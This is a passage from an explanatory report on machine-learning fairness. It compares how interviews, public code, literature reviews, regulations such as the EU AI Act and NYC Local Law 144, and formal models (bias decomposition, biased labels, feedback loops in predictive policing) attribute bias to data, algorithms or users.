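The two columns evidently use different totals, since the percentages correspond to 13, 11 and 5 out of 29, while the counts add up to 49. In-processing comes first in both, but by only two cases in the first column. The most common kind of pre-processing, resampling or reweighting the data, also ties with the most common kind of in-processing, fairness constraints, at 20.7% each. The sample is also small. The researchers' breakdown of mitigation by purpose is consistent with a total of only 22 projects, so most of the 60 probably measured bias without using a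 library to reduce it.

By a different count in the same study, projects used fairness libraries most often at the data stage. Of all 204 projects, 66% used one just after labelling the data, 63% after preparing the model's input variables and 43% after evaluating the model. Many did so at more than one stage. A developer who only measures imbalance in a dataset, without changing anything, counts towards the 66%. Some uses had nothing to do with fairness. In one project that Das and colleagues describe, the developer used a library function to convert a file of comments into another format.

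Counting imports also makes some remedies more visible than others. A team that records more speakers, or copies rare examples until its groups balance, needs no fairness library. Collecting more data, the most common remedy in the survey by Holstein and colleagues, would not appear in this search. Training a model under a fairness constraint is much harder to program from scratch, so a team using this method has good reason to import a library. Post-processing may be under-counted as well, because setting a different threshold for each group takes only a line or two of ordinary code. The 44.8% describes developers who had already turned to a fairness library, so it doesn't measure how often teams in general change the model instead of the data.

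The search had other gaps and may have missed work on data as a result. It covered ordinary Python files but not notebooks, which combine code with charts and notes and which analysts often use to explore and clean data. Das and colleagues also excluded practical projects with a single contributor, and they had no access to companies' private code.

The methods that libraries offer may also influence which ones people use. Das and colleagues list 24 mitigation methods, of which ten change the data (pre-processing), ten change the training (in-processing) and four change the outputs (post-processing). This could help explain why post-processing was the least common family, but not why in-processing was the most common. Pre-processing was the most common in the early years, and in-processing overtook it later. The researchers ran this trend analysis in October 2022 on an earlier set of 78 projects,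 so it doesn't show what has happened since.

Developers were less specific about measuring unfairness than about reducing it. About 83% of the 60 practical projects used general quantities, such as the number of false positives, from which a developer can build a fairness measure. About 17% directly used a measure that compares groups. None used the libraries' measures for individuals or for subgroups, such as women within one ethnic group. A project could therefore reduce a gap between men and women without detecting a larger gap among older women.

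Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 posts from the libraries' own GitHub pages (989 problem reports and requests, and 3,223 comments). They used a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, then merged the resulting 33 groups by hand into ten topics. The largest topic, with a third of the posts, was the use of datasets. The example they give is a question about a dataset that produced an error, which is a software fault and not a bias, so the topic's size may not reflect concern about data bias.

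Another 20% of posts asked for or offered opinions, and 12% concerned methods for handling input variables, such as how to use several protected attributes at once. People also asked how two fairness metrics differed and what fairness meant in a particular setting. Das and colleagues conclude that users often lack the expertise to choose a method and check whether it has worked. The individual questions support this conclusion better than the percentages do, because the posts include discussions among the libraries' developers, for example about whether to rely on an outside package, and more than half of the posts came from Fairlearn.

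### What researchers study

Papers on software fairness focus more on the model. For *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) searched Scopus for computer-science papers that mentioned both "software" and "fairness". Of the 1,722 papers they found, 87 met their criteria, and they added eight more by following citations. They classified 64 of the resulting 95 papers as concerned with model bias, 34 with data bias and 13 with user bias.

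These numbers add up to 111 because some papers are counted more than once. According to the lists behind the totals, 13 papers address both data and model bias, and four of those also address user bias.

Nepomuceno and Petrillo's three labels don't match the three arrows of the loop between data, algorithm and user. They use "user bias" to mean the influence of people who build software, through the assumptions they make when setting requirements or designing a system. This definition excludes a judge who trusts a risk score too much. The 13 papers therefore can't be used as a count of research on user-side bias, and the true number may be even lower. Their "data bias" is closer to the usual broad sense, since it covers both unrepresentative samples and historical prejudice. But it also includes biased data for evaluating a model, which Mehrabi and colleagues place on the arrow from algorithm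 to user.

The large figure for model bias partly reflects what researchers choose to study. Thirteen of the 95 papers propose methods for testing or verifying software, and Nepomuceno and Petrillo classify 12 of these under model bias and none under data bias. A typical fairness test gives a finished model two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, and checks whether the outputs differ. A failed test shows that the model behaves unfairly, but the model may have learned that behaviour from its data. Only 21 papers aimed to explain bias, compared with 75 that aimed to find it and 56 that aimed to reduce it.

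Researchers who work on models still often refer to methods that change data. Thirteen of the papers mentioned reweighting, more than any other approach, and ten mentioned Fair-SMOTE, which balances a dataset by adding artificial examples. These counts don't show that the researchers attributed unfairness to data, since papers often mention an established method only for comparison.

Nepomuceno and Petrillo's mapping assigns 45 papers to post-processing, compared with 33 for pre-processing and 30 for in-processing, whereas Das and colleagues found that post-processing was the least used family in public code on GitHub. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Nepomuceno and Petrillo include any work that happens after training, even tests that leave the model's outputs unchanged, while Das and colleagues counted only methods that alter the outputs.

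In another literature review, *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025) found slightly more papers on data preparation than on any other stage. The counts overlap because one paper can cover several stages. They read 135 papers, noted 414 possible practices and merged those that described similar actions into the list of 28 that developers rated in the group's later survey.

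| Stage of development | Papers | Practices before merging | Practices after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 16 | 38 | 3 |
| Data preparation | 55 | 119 | 7 |
| Model building | 44 | 109 | 4 |
| Training and testing | 38 | 65 | 6 |
| Verification and validation | 51 | 77 | 5 |
| Maintenance and evolution | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Data preparation ranks first in every column, but that ranking depends on how the work is divided into stages. Model building and the training and testing stage together account for 174 of the 414 original practices, or 42%, compared with 29% for data preparation. The practice with the most support, which appears in 27 papers, is designing learning methods to satisfy a particular definition of fairness, and it also belongs to model building.

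Voria and colleagues observe in their introduction to the catalogue that most research has focused on choosing algorithms and reducing bias during training. They later call data preparation the most critical phase for fairness practices. Their counts show that researchers often write about data preparation, but not that it does the most good, since a method can appear in many papers because it is easy to study.

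The two reviews also sorted papers differently, Nepomuceno and Petrillo by the kind of bias addressed and Voria and colleagues by the stage at which a developer could apply the advice. A paper that balances a dataset to stop a model from amplifying small differences could count under model bias in the first review and data preparation in the second. Their searches also differed, since the search for Voria and colleagues' catalogue required the terms "machine learning" and "pipeline" as well as "fairness".

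### Experiments on ready-made data

Much of this research relies on a few public datasets. Of the 95 papers that Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, 48 used Adult, 37 used German Credit and 30 used COMPAS data. Fairness research at the main machine learning conferences shows a similar concentration. In more than 500 articles from 2014 to mid-2021, researchers used over 200 datasets, but more than 100 of these appeared only once. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS data in 81 and German Credit in 35.

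The Adult dataset contains answers to an American population survey from March 1994, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS data cover defendants in one Florida county whom the COMPAS tool scored in 2013 and 2014. A researcher who downloads either dataset can reweight the records, change labels or remove variables, but can't ask the 1994 respondents a different question or watch how a judge used a score. So even "changing the data" means adjusting records that already exist.

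This makes data look harder to change than they are for many commercial teams. It also leaves practitioners' favourite remedy, collecting new data, out of the comparison. An experiment on the Adult dataset can show whether reweighting works better than a fairness constraint, but not whether collecting new data would work better than either.

Familiar datasets can also contain faults that rearranging the data won't fix. Researchers have repeatedly used sex as a protected attribute in German Credit, although the dataset's coding doesn't reliably identify each person's sex. In Adult, the $50,000 income threshold strongly affects both a model's accuracy and its apparent fairness. A researcher who changes only the algorithm may never notice either problem. The reason to keep using these datasets is that their wide use makes results easier to compare.

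### The European Union's AI Act

Regulations show what governments expect teams to check. The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law amended in 2026, concern high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants or decide who gets credit. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, who use it in their work.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their datasets for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Providers must also consider where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what the data are supposed to measure. Under that last duty, a provider that uses medical cost as a proxy for medical need would have to state the assumption, which lets reviewers question it.

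The Act requires the datasets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. The Act doesn't specify which groups a provider must compare or which fairness criterion a model must meet. "Sufficiently" could refer to a group's share of the population or to the number of examples a model needs.

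Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers a problem that a check of the dataset would miss. It requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. This is the Act's clearest reference to user-side bias. However, a provider could meet the awareness requirement with warnings and training, without measuring whether people defer to the system less.

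Article 15 addresses feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A company that trains a new model each year on records shaped by the last one might argue that neither model "continues to learn". Article 10 helps to cover such cases, because its duty to examine datasets applies especially where outputs influence future inputs.

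The Act therefore covers all three arrows of the loop, but unevenly. Data has a long article with a list of practices, while over-reliance and feedback loops each have a single provision within a broader article.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act changed the rules on using sensitive information to look for bias. Many teams lack records of protected attributes, and European law normally restricts the use of some of these, including ethnicity, religion and health. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers and to the providers of other AI systems and models, as shown in the marked-up text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the international law firm Osborne Clarke.

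The introduction to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains that harmful biases can result from what deployers do and can arise in systems outside the high-risk category. Its example is a scoring tool for permit or licence applications that in effect shuts some groups out of a public service. This account of where bias comes from is broader than Article 10 alone would suggest.

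Under the exception, a team may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must restrict and document access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends. It must also keep the data from other parties, which could make it difficult to give individual records to an outside auditor. The article "does not create any obligation" for deployers, or for providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias.

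The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet because the amendment postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for many of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, attributes the outcome partly to pressure from industry and Germany in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), and objects that people must wait longer for important safeguards.

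Articles 10, 14 and 15 are thus evidence of what legislators consider important, not of current practice. The new exception for sensitive data is meant to let providers lawfully start looking for bias before the duties apply.

### Guidance and standards

In Special Publication 1270 (2022), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from the procedures and history of institutions, human bias from the way people think and make decisions, and statistical and computational bias from data and algorithms. NIST criticises efforts to deal with AI bias for concentrating on computational factors, such as representative datasets and fair algorithms, and overlooking systemic and human bias. The European articles partly share this narrow focus.

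NIST puts data and models in the same category, so its complaint applies equally to an engineer who balances a dataset and to one who adds a fairness constraint. NIST also warns against choosing datasets because they are available rather than because they suit the task, a criticism that fits the repeated use of the Adult dataset. The publication is voluntary guidance, and NIST's complaint is a judgement about the field, not a count like the ones from GitHub or Scopus.

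International standards bodies take a similarly broad view. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, attributes unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions. Their later specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), concentrates on treating bias in models that classify cases or predict numbers.

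IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for considering bias throughout a system's life. Teams document their decisions in a "bias profile", identify the people the system may affect, and check how well the data represent them. Following such a standard involves work that would rarely appear on GitHub, such as talking with people who will never use the software but may lose a job or a loan because of it.

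### New York City's test of outcomes

New York City requires employers to look at the results of automated hiring and promotion tools. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in these decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the findings.

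For each sex and ethnic category, and for combinations of the two, the auditor calculates a selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most selected category. The result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / highest selection rate of any category

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 30 of 100 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the proportion of each group that scores above the median.

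The calculation is close to demographic parity, which would give a ratio of 1. Like demographic parity, it isn't directly affected by label bias, but it ignores real differences in qualifications. It also doesn't show what caused a disparity, since the same ratio of 0.75 could come from a sample with few women, prejudiced ratings in the training data or a badly chosen training objective.

The law mainly makes employers measure and disclose a difference. It doesn't set a minimum ratio, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Even measuring the difference would be a change for many teams, since few of the practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed used fairness metrics. The audit doesn't examine how recruiters interpret a score or whether the tool discourages some people from applying, so it leaves out much of the user's side.

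### How one project could appear in each record

An imaginary bank's credit model rejects too many creditworthy women. The product manager orders more records of female borrowers, and an analyst balances the dataset with a few lines of ordinary code. An engineer then uses Fairlearn to train the model under a fairness constraint, and a researcher on the team publishes a method for testing the finished model. Before release, a lawyer documents the dataset and warns loan officers in writing not to rely too heavily on the score.

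The manager would tell an interviewer about data. If the bank's code were public, a search of it would find in-processing methods. A literature review would probably classify the paper under model bias. An inspector would find a long account of the dataset in the lawyer's file and a short one of human oversight. All four descriptions would be accurate, but none would show why the model had rejected the women.

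| Record | Main emphasis | Attention to how people use outputs | Why the emphasis may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and surveys | Data | Little | Practitioners describe the work they know and control |
| Public code | In-processing, by a small margin | None measured | Das and colleagues could count only methods that developers imported from fairness libraries |
| Papers on software fairness | Model bias | Very little; "user bias" means the influence of builders | Nepomuceno and Petrillo include many tests of finished models, whatever the cause of the bias |
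| Catalogue of fairness practices | Data preparation, by a small margin | Little | Voria and colleagues sorted advice by stage and split work on models between stages |
| EU AI Act | Data, in most detail | A duty to support awareness of over-reliance | Officials can inspect documents about a dataset more easily than they can observe people's decisions |
| NIST guidance | Human and systemic factors | Substantial | NIST set out to correct what it saw as neglect |
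| New York City's hiring law | Differences in selection rates | Little | Auditors can compare results without knowing their cause |

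## Arguments and mathematical models of where bias comes from

Researchers have argued about what causes bias, and their arguments depend partly on what each side means by "data" and "algorithm". Some have built mathematical models to trace a disparity to its origin. These models are more exact than the arguments, and they show that more data can close a gap between groups, leave it unchanged or even widen it.

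### The dispute over LeCun's tweet

In June 2020, Twitter users tried PULSE, a tool that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. It turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. VentureBeat reported that it also gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair and Asian women white features. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The network had learned from mainly white faces. He predicted that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

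Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that harms could not be reduced to dataset bias. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange, in which LeCun explained that he had been talking about this particular system. He listed the data, features, model architecture, training objective and deployment as causes of bias, but he considered data the primary source in deep learning, where models learn features from raw pixels. Engineers used to choose image features by hand, and their choices could favour some people over others.

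A good argument for this view is that a standard network architecture contains nothing about ethnicity or sex. An engineer who replaces one standard architecture with another has little reason to expect the errors to move from Black faces to white ones, but replacing the training pictures could well move them. The data would then determine which group gets more errors, even if the architecture affects how many more. LeCun's preferred remedy, showing the network each category of example equally often during training, follows from this argument.

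But if changing the data would remove a bias, changing something else might remove it too. Suppose a model performs badly on a group because the group is rare and because training minimises the average error, which gives rare cases little weight. Either adding examples of the group or weighting all groups equally in the objective would help. Neither cause has a separate share of the result, just as the length and width of a field have no separate shares of its area. Maxim Raginsky, another researcher in the exchange, similarly described learning as an interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and objective. LeCun's remedy is also hard to classify, since showing rare categories more often is partly a choice about training.

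The choice of error measure does matter, though not necessarily in the direction El Mahdi El Mhamdi suggested in a well-known but less convincing objection to LeCun. He argued that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but that more people might look Black if it minimised absolute error. Suppose 100 faces fit a blurred patch equally well, and the patch has a brightness of 0.8 in 70 of them and 0.3 in the other 30. Minimising squared error gives the mean, 0.65, while minimising absolute error gives the median, 0.8, which is unaffected by the darker faces.

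Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, makes a more substantial case that model design itself adds harm. The designer's choices affect how much of a skew in the data reaches the output, as with the model that exaggerated the shortage of male cooks in its training images. Hooker also cites experiments on model compression and privacy protection, and argues that decisions such as how long to train can affect accuracy for under-represented groups.

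Hooker also argues that resampling or reweighting data is often impractical, because developers must know in advance which sensitive features cause the problem and have complete labels for those features and all their proxies, which many teams lack. She therefore considers better model design less burdensome than comprehensive data collection. This is plausible for general design choices such as how long to train, but a fairness constraint that compares groups usually needs the same labels as reweighting.

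LeCun and Hooker disagree more about which cause of bias to work on than about what the causes are. Neither the tweet nor the argument about labels measures how much harm each cause does in practice.

### What counts as the algorithm

In the philosophy paper *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) attributes part of the dispute over algorithmic bias to different meanings of the word "algorithm". Some people mean pure mathematics, which it would be absurd to call racist. Others mean a whole automated system together with the institution that uses it, which can clearly discriminate. Stinson uses an intermediate meaning common in computer science, a set of rules for a particular task. Under this definition, the same rule can be harmless in one task and discriminatory in another.

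Stinson's simplest example is alphabetical order. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically but were slow to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, waited two weeks longer for lessons to start. The list of names contained no error, so correcting the data could not have fixed the problem. A random order would have spread the delay across ethnic groups.

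In 2020 the British authorities cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and adjusted teachers' proposed grades with a model that relied heavily on each school's past results. If a school had never produced a top grade, no pupil there could receive one, however good that pupil's own record. Stinson attributes this fault to the model, because the past results described the schools accurately enough. One could reply that those results already reflected unequal schooling. Both views are reasonable, because the model turned an inequality between schools into a limit on individual pupils.

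A result from Ghadiri and colleagues, which Stinson recounts, more clearly separates the algorithm's contribution to bias from the data's. It concerns k-means, a standard method that divides points into k clusters by placing k centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose 500 people in a large group have a score of 0, another 500 in that group have a score of 10, and all ten people in a small group have a score of 30. With two centres at 0 and 10, the squared distances add up to 4,000, all from the small group. With centres at 5 and 30, they add up to 25,000. The method therefore splits the large group and treats the small one as outliers, although every score is correct. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective, and their version gave each group a centre using the same data.

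Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. A fault can be in the dataset and still be the responsibility of the engineer who chose that dataset. This distinction answers the computer scientist Charles Isbell's worry that LeCun's position would relieve designers of the duty to examine their assumptions.

### The objection about power and labour

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, object to the search for biased data. In 2015, Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because its system for enforcing the "real name" policy failed to recognise their names. An engineer might blame a shortage of Indigenous names in the training data. Miceli and colleagues accept that this explanation "is not wrong", but it leaves out who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs the policy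 at all.

Miceli and colleagues make a similar argument about the people who label data. Researchers often treat these workers' opinions as a source of bias and try to correct for them. The workers they interviewed in Argentina earned about $1.80 an hour, and one Venezuelan worker had a monthly pension worth about one dollar. Clients and managers tell such workers how to label the data, and online platforms may ban those who ignore the instructions. Some apparent "worker bias" may therefore reflect the client's view of the world.

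A study could test whether labels depend more on workers' opinions or on their instructions by comparing how much the labels change when workers with different opinions get the same instructions with how much they change when the instructions are rewritten. Miceli and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their interviews explain why workers would obey instructions, but don't measure how many labels are distorted as a result.

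Some researchers argue that data are always biased, because the usual definition of bias as distortion assumes a true value that doesn't exist. This argument is stronger for some variables than for others. A hospital's records can be wrong about whether a patient died, because that question has a true answer. But whether a name is "real" depends on a rule that somebody made, so a more accurate classifier would only apply the rule more consistently. And if every dataset is biased in the same sense, calling data biased doesn't help anyone choose the better of two hospital records.

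The objection is strongest where a system could work equally well for every group and still do harm. Miceli and colleagues give the example of accurate facial recognition used by an oppressive government. Repairing the dataset would not solve that problem. But when people have reason to build a system, analyzing power doesn't replace finding the cause of its errors. Even if Indigenous users had controlled Facebook's policy, its engineers would still have had to find out whether the system lacked examples or contained a bad rule about the number of words in a name.

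### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) offer a way to make that diagnosis. They divide a model's error for each group into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available variables.
- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises when the model's typical prediction differs from the best possible one. "Typical" refers to an average or majority vote over many training sets of the same size.
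- **Variance** is the error that arises because a model trained on one particular set differs from that typical prediction.

With N, B and V for these parts and subscripts for the two groups, the gap in error is:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, the terms have weights. For example, variance has a negative weight where the typical prediction differs from the best one, because departing from the typical prediction then corrects a mistake.

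Suppose a model has the following errors, in percentage points:

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Group 1 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 22 |
| Difference | 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 |

More examples reduce variance. With unlimited data of the same kind, variance would disappear in both groups and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 5. A more flexible model could remove the one-point difference in bias. The four-point difference in noise would remain until somebody measured new variables, such as a laboratory test that predicts the outcome in group 1. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of similar people in which the gap is especially large to find out which variables might help.

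Differences in noise and variance can also offset each other. If group 0 has 10 percentage points of error from noise and 2 from variance, while group 1 has 5 from noise and 7 from variance, with no bias in either, both groups have an error of 12%. Unlimited data would eliminate the variance and reduce the errors to 10% and 5%, so collecting more data would help both groups but create a gap between them.

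Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors across them without new information or extra bias or variance. A fairness constraint can then equalise the errors only by moving predictions away from the best possible ones. They therefore recommend finding the source of a gap before constraining the model.

To estimate what more data would achieve, they fit a learning curve for each group:

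error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples from the group, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the error that remains with unlimited data. If α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.10, the error is 20% with 400 examples, 15% with 1,600 and 12% with 10,000, and it never falls below 10%. Such a curve could have helped the captioning team whose developer complained that estimates of how much data a fix would need were often wrong.

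The curve is itself uncertain, because δ is hard to estimate from a limited sample. Noise and bias are also hard to separate when a model uses many variables. Variance is easier to estimate, since one can train the model repeatedly on resampled data, but *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that Chen and colleagues did not measure it directly in their experiments.

A larger limitation is that the decomposition leaves out historical bias in the labels. All three parts measure error against the recorded outcome, so all three would be zero for a hiring model that perfectly reproduced prejudiced ratings. In the story of the two engineers, the decomposition would help the one with the smile detector but not her colleague.

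### When the labels are wrong

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask whether a fairness constraint can bring a model closer to the truth when the training labels are biased against one group.

Suppose groups A and B each have 200 job applicants. In each group, the 100 with strong applications are qualified and the 100 with weak applications are unqualified. The records for group A are correct, but prejudiced raters have marked 60 of the qualified applicants in group B as unqualified.

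The model's only information about these 100 people is that their applications are strong, so it must treat them alike. Accepting them all contradicts 60 records and rejecting them all contradicts 40, so a classifier that simply fits the records rejects them all. With ten times as much data from the same raters, the split would be 600 to 400 and the classifier would still reject everyone in the group.

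Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people with favourable records. A classifier that rejects the strong applicants in B must therefore also reject those in A, which contradicts many correct records.

| Rule | Records contradicted in A | Records contradicted in B | Total | Equal opportunity on the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants from A only | 0 | 40 | 40 | No |
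| Accept strong applicants from both groups | 0 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Reject everyone | 100 | 40 | 140 | Yes |
| Accept everyone | 100 | 160 | 260 | Yes |

Of the rules that equal opportunity permits, the one that contradicts the fewest recorded outcomes is the correct one. Equal opportunity works here, even though it relies on recorded outcomes, because the raters' mistakes were random among the qualified people in group B, so the 40 who kept a favourable record are representative of all 100. This would no longer hold if the raters had marked down only graduates of certain colleges and the model could see which college each person attended.

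Equalized odds would exclude the correct rule because its false positive rates, as measured from the records, differ between the groups. The rule accepts 60 of the 160 people recorded as unqualified in group B and none of those in group A. Demographic parity would allow the rule in this example, since the rule accepts half of each group. But if half of the qualified people in B were missing from the data, the rule would accept a third of B (50 of 150), and demographic parity would exclude it. Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate for this reason.

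Changing the data can also work. If developers count each favourable record in group B four times, the strong applicants have a weight of 160 in favour and 60 against. This reweighting makes the share of favourable records in B equal to the share in A, but it can fail when some records are mislabelled and others are missing. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, so that group B begins with 100 qualified and 300 unqualified people. Raters mislabel 50 of the qualified people as unqualified, and 200 of the unqualified people never enter the data. Of the 200 remaining records, 50 are favourable. This is a quarter, the same share as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. The qualified people in B now have 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable records, and slightly more bias would lead the classifier to reject them.

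Blum and Stangl prove that training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if both of these inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

In these formulas, r is group B's share of the population and η is the chance that a person's true outcome differs from the best prediction. Truly qualified people in B stay in the dataset with probability β₊, and truly unqualified people in B stay with probability β₋. A qualified person in B gets an unfavourable label with probability ν. In the example, r = 0.5, η = 0, β₊ = β₋ = 1 and ν = 0.6, so the left-hand sides are 0.4 and 1.

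The theorem also assumes that the best classifier accepts the same share of both groups and has the same error rate η in each, with errors spread evenly, so the groups' true rates of qualification are equal. Group A's data must be unbiased, the classifier must be able to distinguish the groups, and the data must be unlimited. Both inequalities hold whenever group B makes up at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter.

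The remedy fails when an inequality does not hold. Suppose group A still has 200 people but group B has 300, half of them qualified, and raters mislabel 90% of those 150 as unqualified. Accepting the qualified applicants from both groups contradicts 135 records, while rejecting everyone contradicts only 115, so the constrained classifier rejects everyone. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other data distributions and types of classifier, but still requires the best classifier to be fair already.

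### When past discrimination makes a model more favourable

Prejudice can also affect who enters the dataset, even when every label is correct. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on such data can favour the group that suffered discrimination.

Their hiring case depends on information that the manager sees and the dataset lacks, such as an impression from an interview. Suppose all the applicants have the same CV, and in each group equal numbers would have a productivity of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The manager judges productivity correctly but hires white applicants at 60 or above and Black applicants only at 80 or above. The white employees average 75 and the Black employees 85. A model trained on these employees' race, CV and productivity therefore predicts higher productivity for Black applicants, although the true average is 70 in both groups.

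The result depends on what the developer trains the model to predict:

| What the model learns to predict | White applicants | Black applicants | Effect of the manager's prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of people hired | 75 | 85 | Reversed |
| Whether the manager hired the applicant | 80% | 40% | Inherited |
| Productivity, with zero for everyone rejected | 60 | 34 | Inherited |

Rambachan and Roth call the first outcome "bias reversal". In their main example, prejudiced police search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than white pedestrians. The searches of Black pedestrians therefore find contraband less often than they would under a stricter standard, and a model trained on the results predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians.

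They tested this with New York police data from 2008 to 2013, which covered more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models, and selectively removed searches to simulate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model that predicted contraband among people who were searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. The models that predicted searches, or that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more Black people there.

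Bias reversal doesn't make the model accurate or fair. In the hiring example, the prediction for Black applicants is 15 points too high, and greater prejudice would increase the error. The theory assumes that outcomes are measured correctly, so it doesn't apply if managers underrate the Black employees they hire or if police fabricate evidence. It also doesn't account for sample size. A manager who hired only a few Black applicants would leave the model with little data about them, so its predictions for them could vary widely.

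These results undermine the popular phrase "bias in, bias out" as a general rule. They also show that blaming "biased past decisions" is too vague, since the same manager's prejudice can bias a model in opposite directions.

### How a feedback loop creates a disparity

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a system that learns from the crimes police discover. One officer covers two areas, and the system chooses where to send the officer each day by drawing a ball from an urn, red for area A and black for area B. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, the system adds another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the area the officer did not visit do not enter the data.

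Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer visits A first and finds a crime, the urn then contains two red balls and one black, and the chance of visiting A rises to two-thirds. Over time, A's share of visits settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with at least three-quarters of the visits.

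Unequal starting records have a lasting effect. In the data that Ensign and colleagues used, two areas of Oakland, California, had 609 and 379 past incidents. If an urn model started with those numbers and the true crime rates were equal, the first area would end up with about 62% of police visits, close to its share of the old records. Years of accurate new reports would not correct the disparity, because the number of reports from each area depends on how often police visit it.

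A small real difference has a more extreme effect. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the system eventually sends every patrol to B. Visits in proportion to crime would give B about 52%. Area B gains slightly more balls at first, which brings more visits and therefore still more balls. In formal terms, A's expected share of new balls is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

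where n is the number of balls for an area and λ its crime rate. The correct share would be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B), without the ball counts.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true rates of 10% and 11%, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives B about 54% of visits, which is still wrong but far from a runaway. The risk of a runaway therefore depends heavily on how much of the data comes from police discoveries.

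Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that changes only the data. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B, so extra visits no longer produce extra records. They tested this by simulating PredPol, a commercial policing program, in the two Oakland areas. Without the correction, the share of patrols sent to each area varied widely between runs. With it, the shares still fluctuated considerably, but around the correct values. The correction assumes that discoveries and reports reflect true crime rates, which is doubtful where residents of some areas avoid calling the police.

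The officer in the urn model always follows the system's choice, but in practice people combine advice with their own beliefs. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* describes a simulation in which biased advice from an algorithm affected outcomes more than equally biased advice from people. Human advisers are inconsistent, which weakens a shared bias, while the algorithm gives the same biased advice each time. But inconsistency is also unfair. The paper cites a Miami court building where a Colombian asylum seeker was almost 17 times more likely to be allowed to stay with the most lenient judge than with the strictest.

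### What the models can settle

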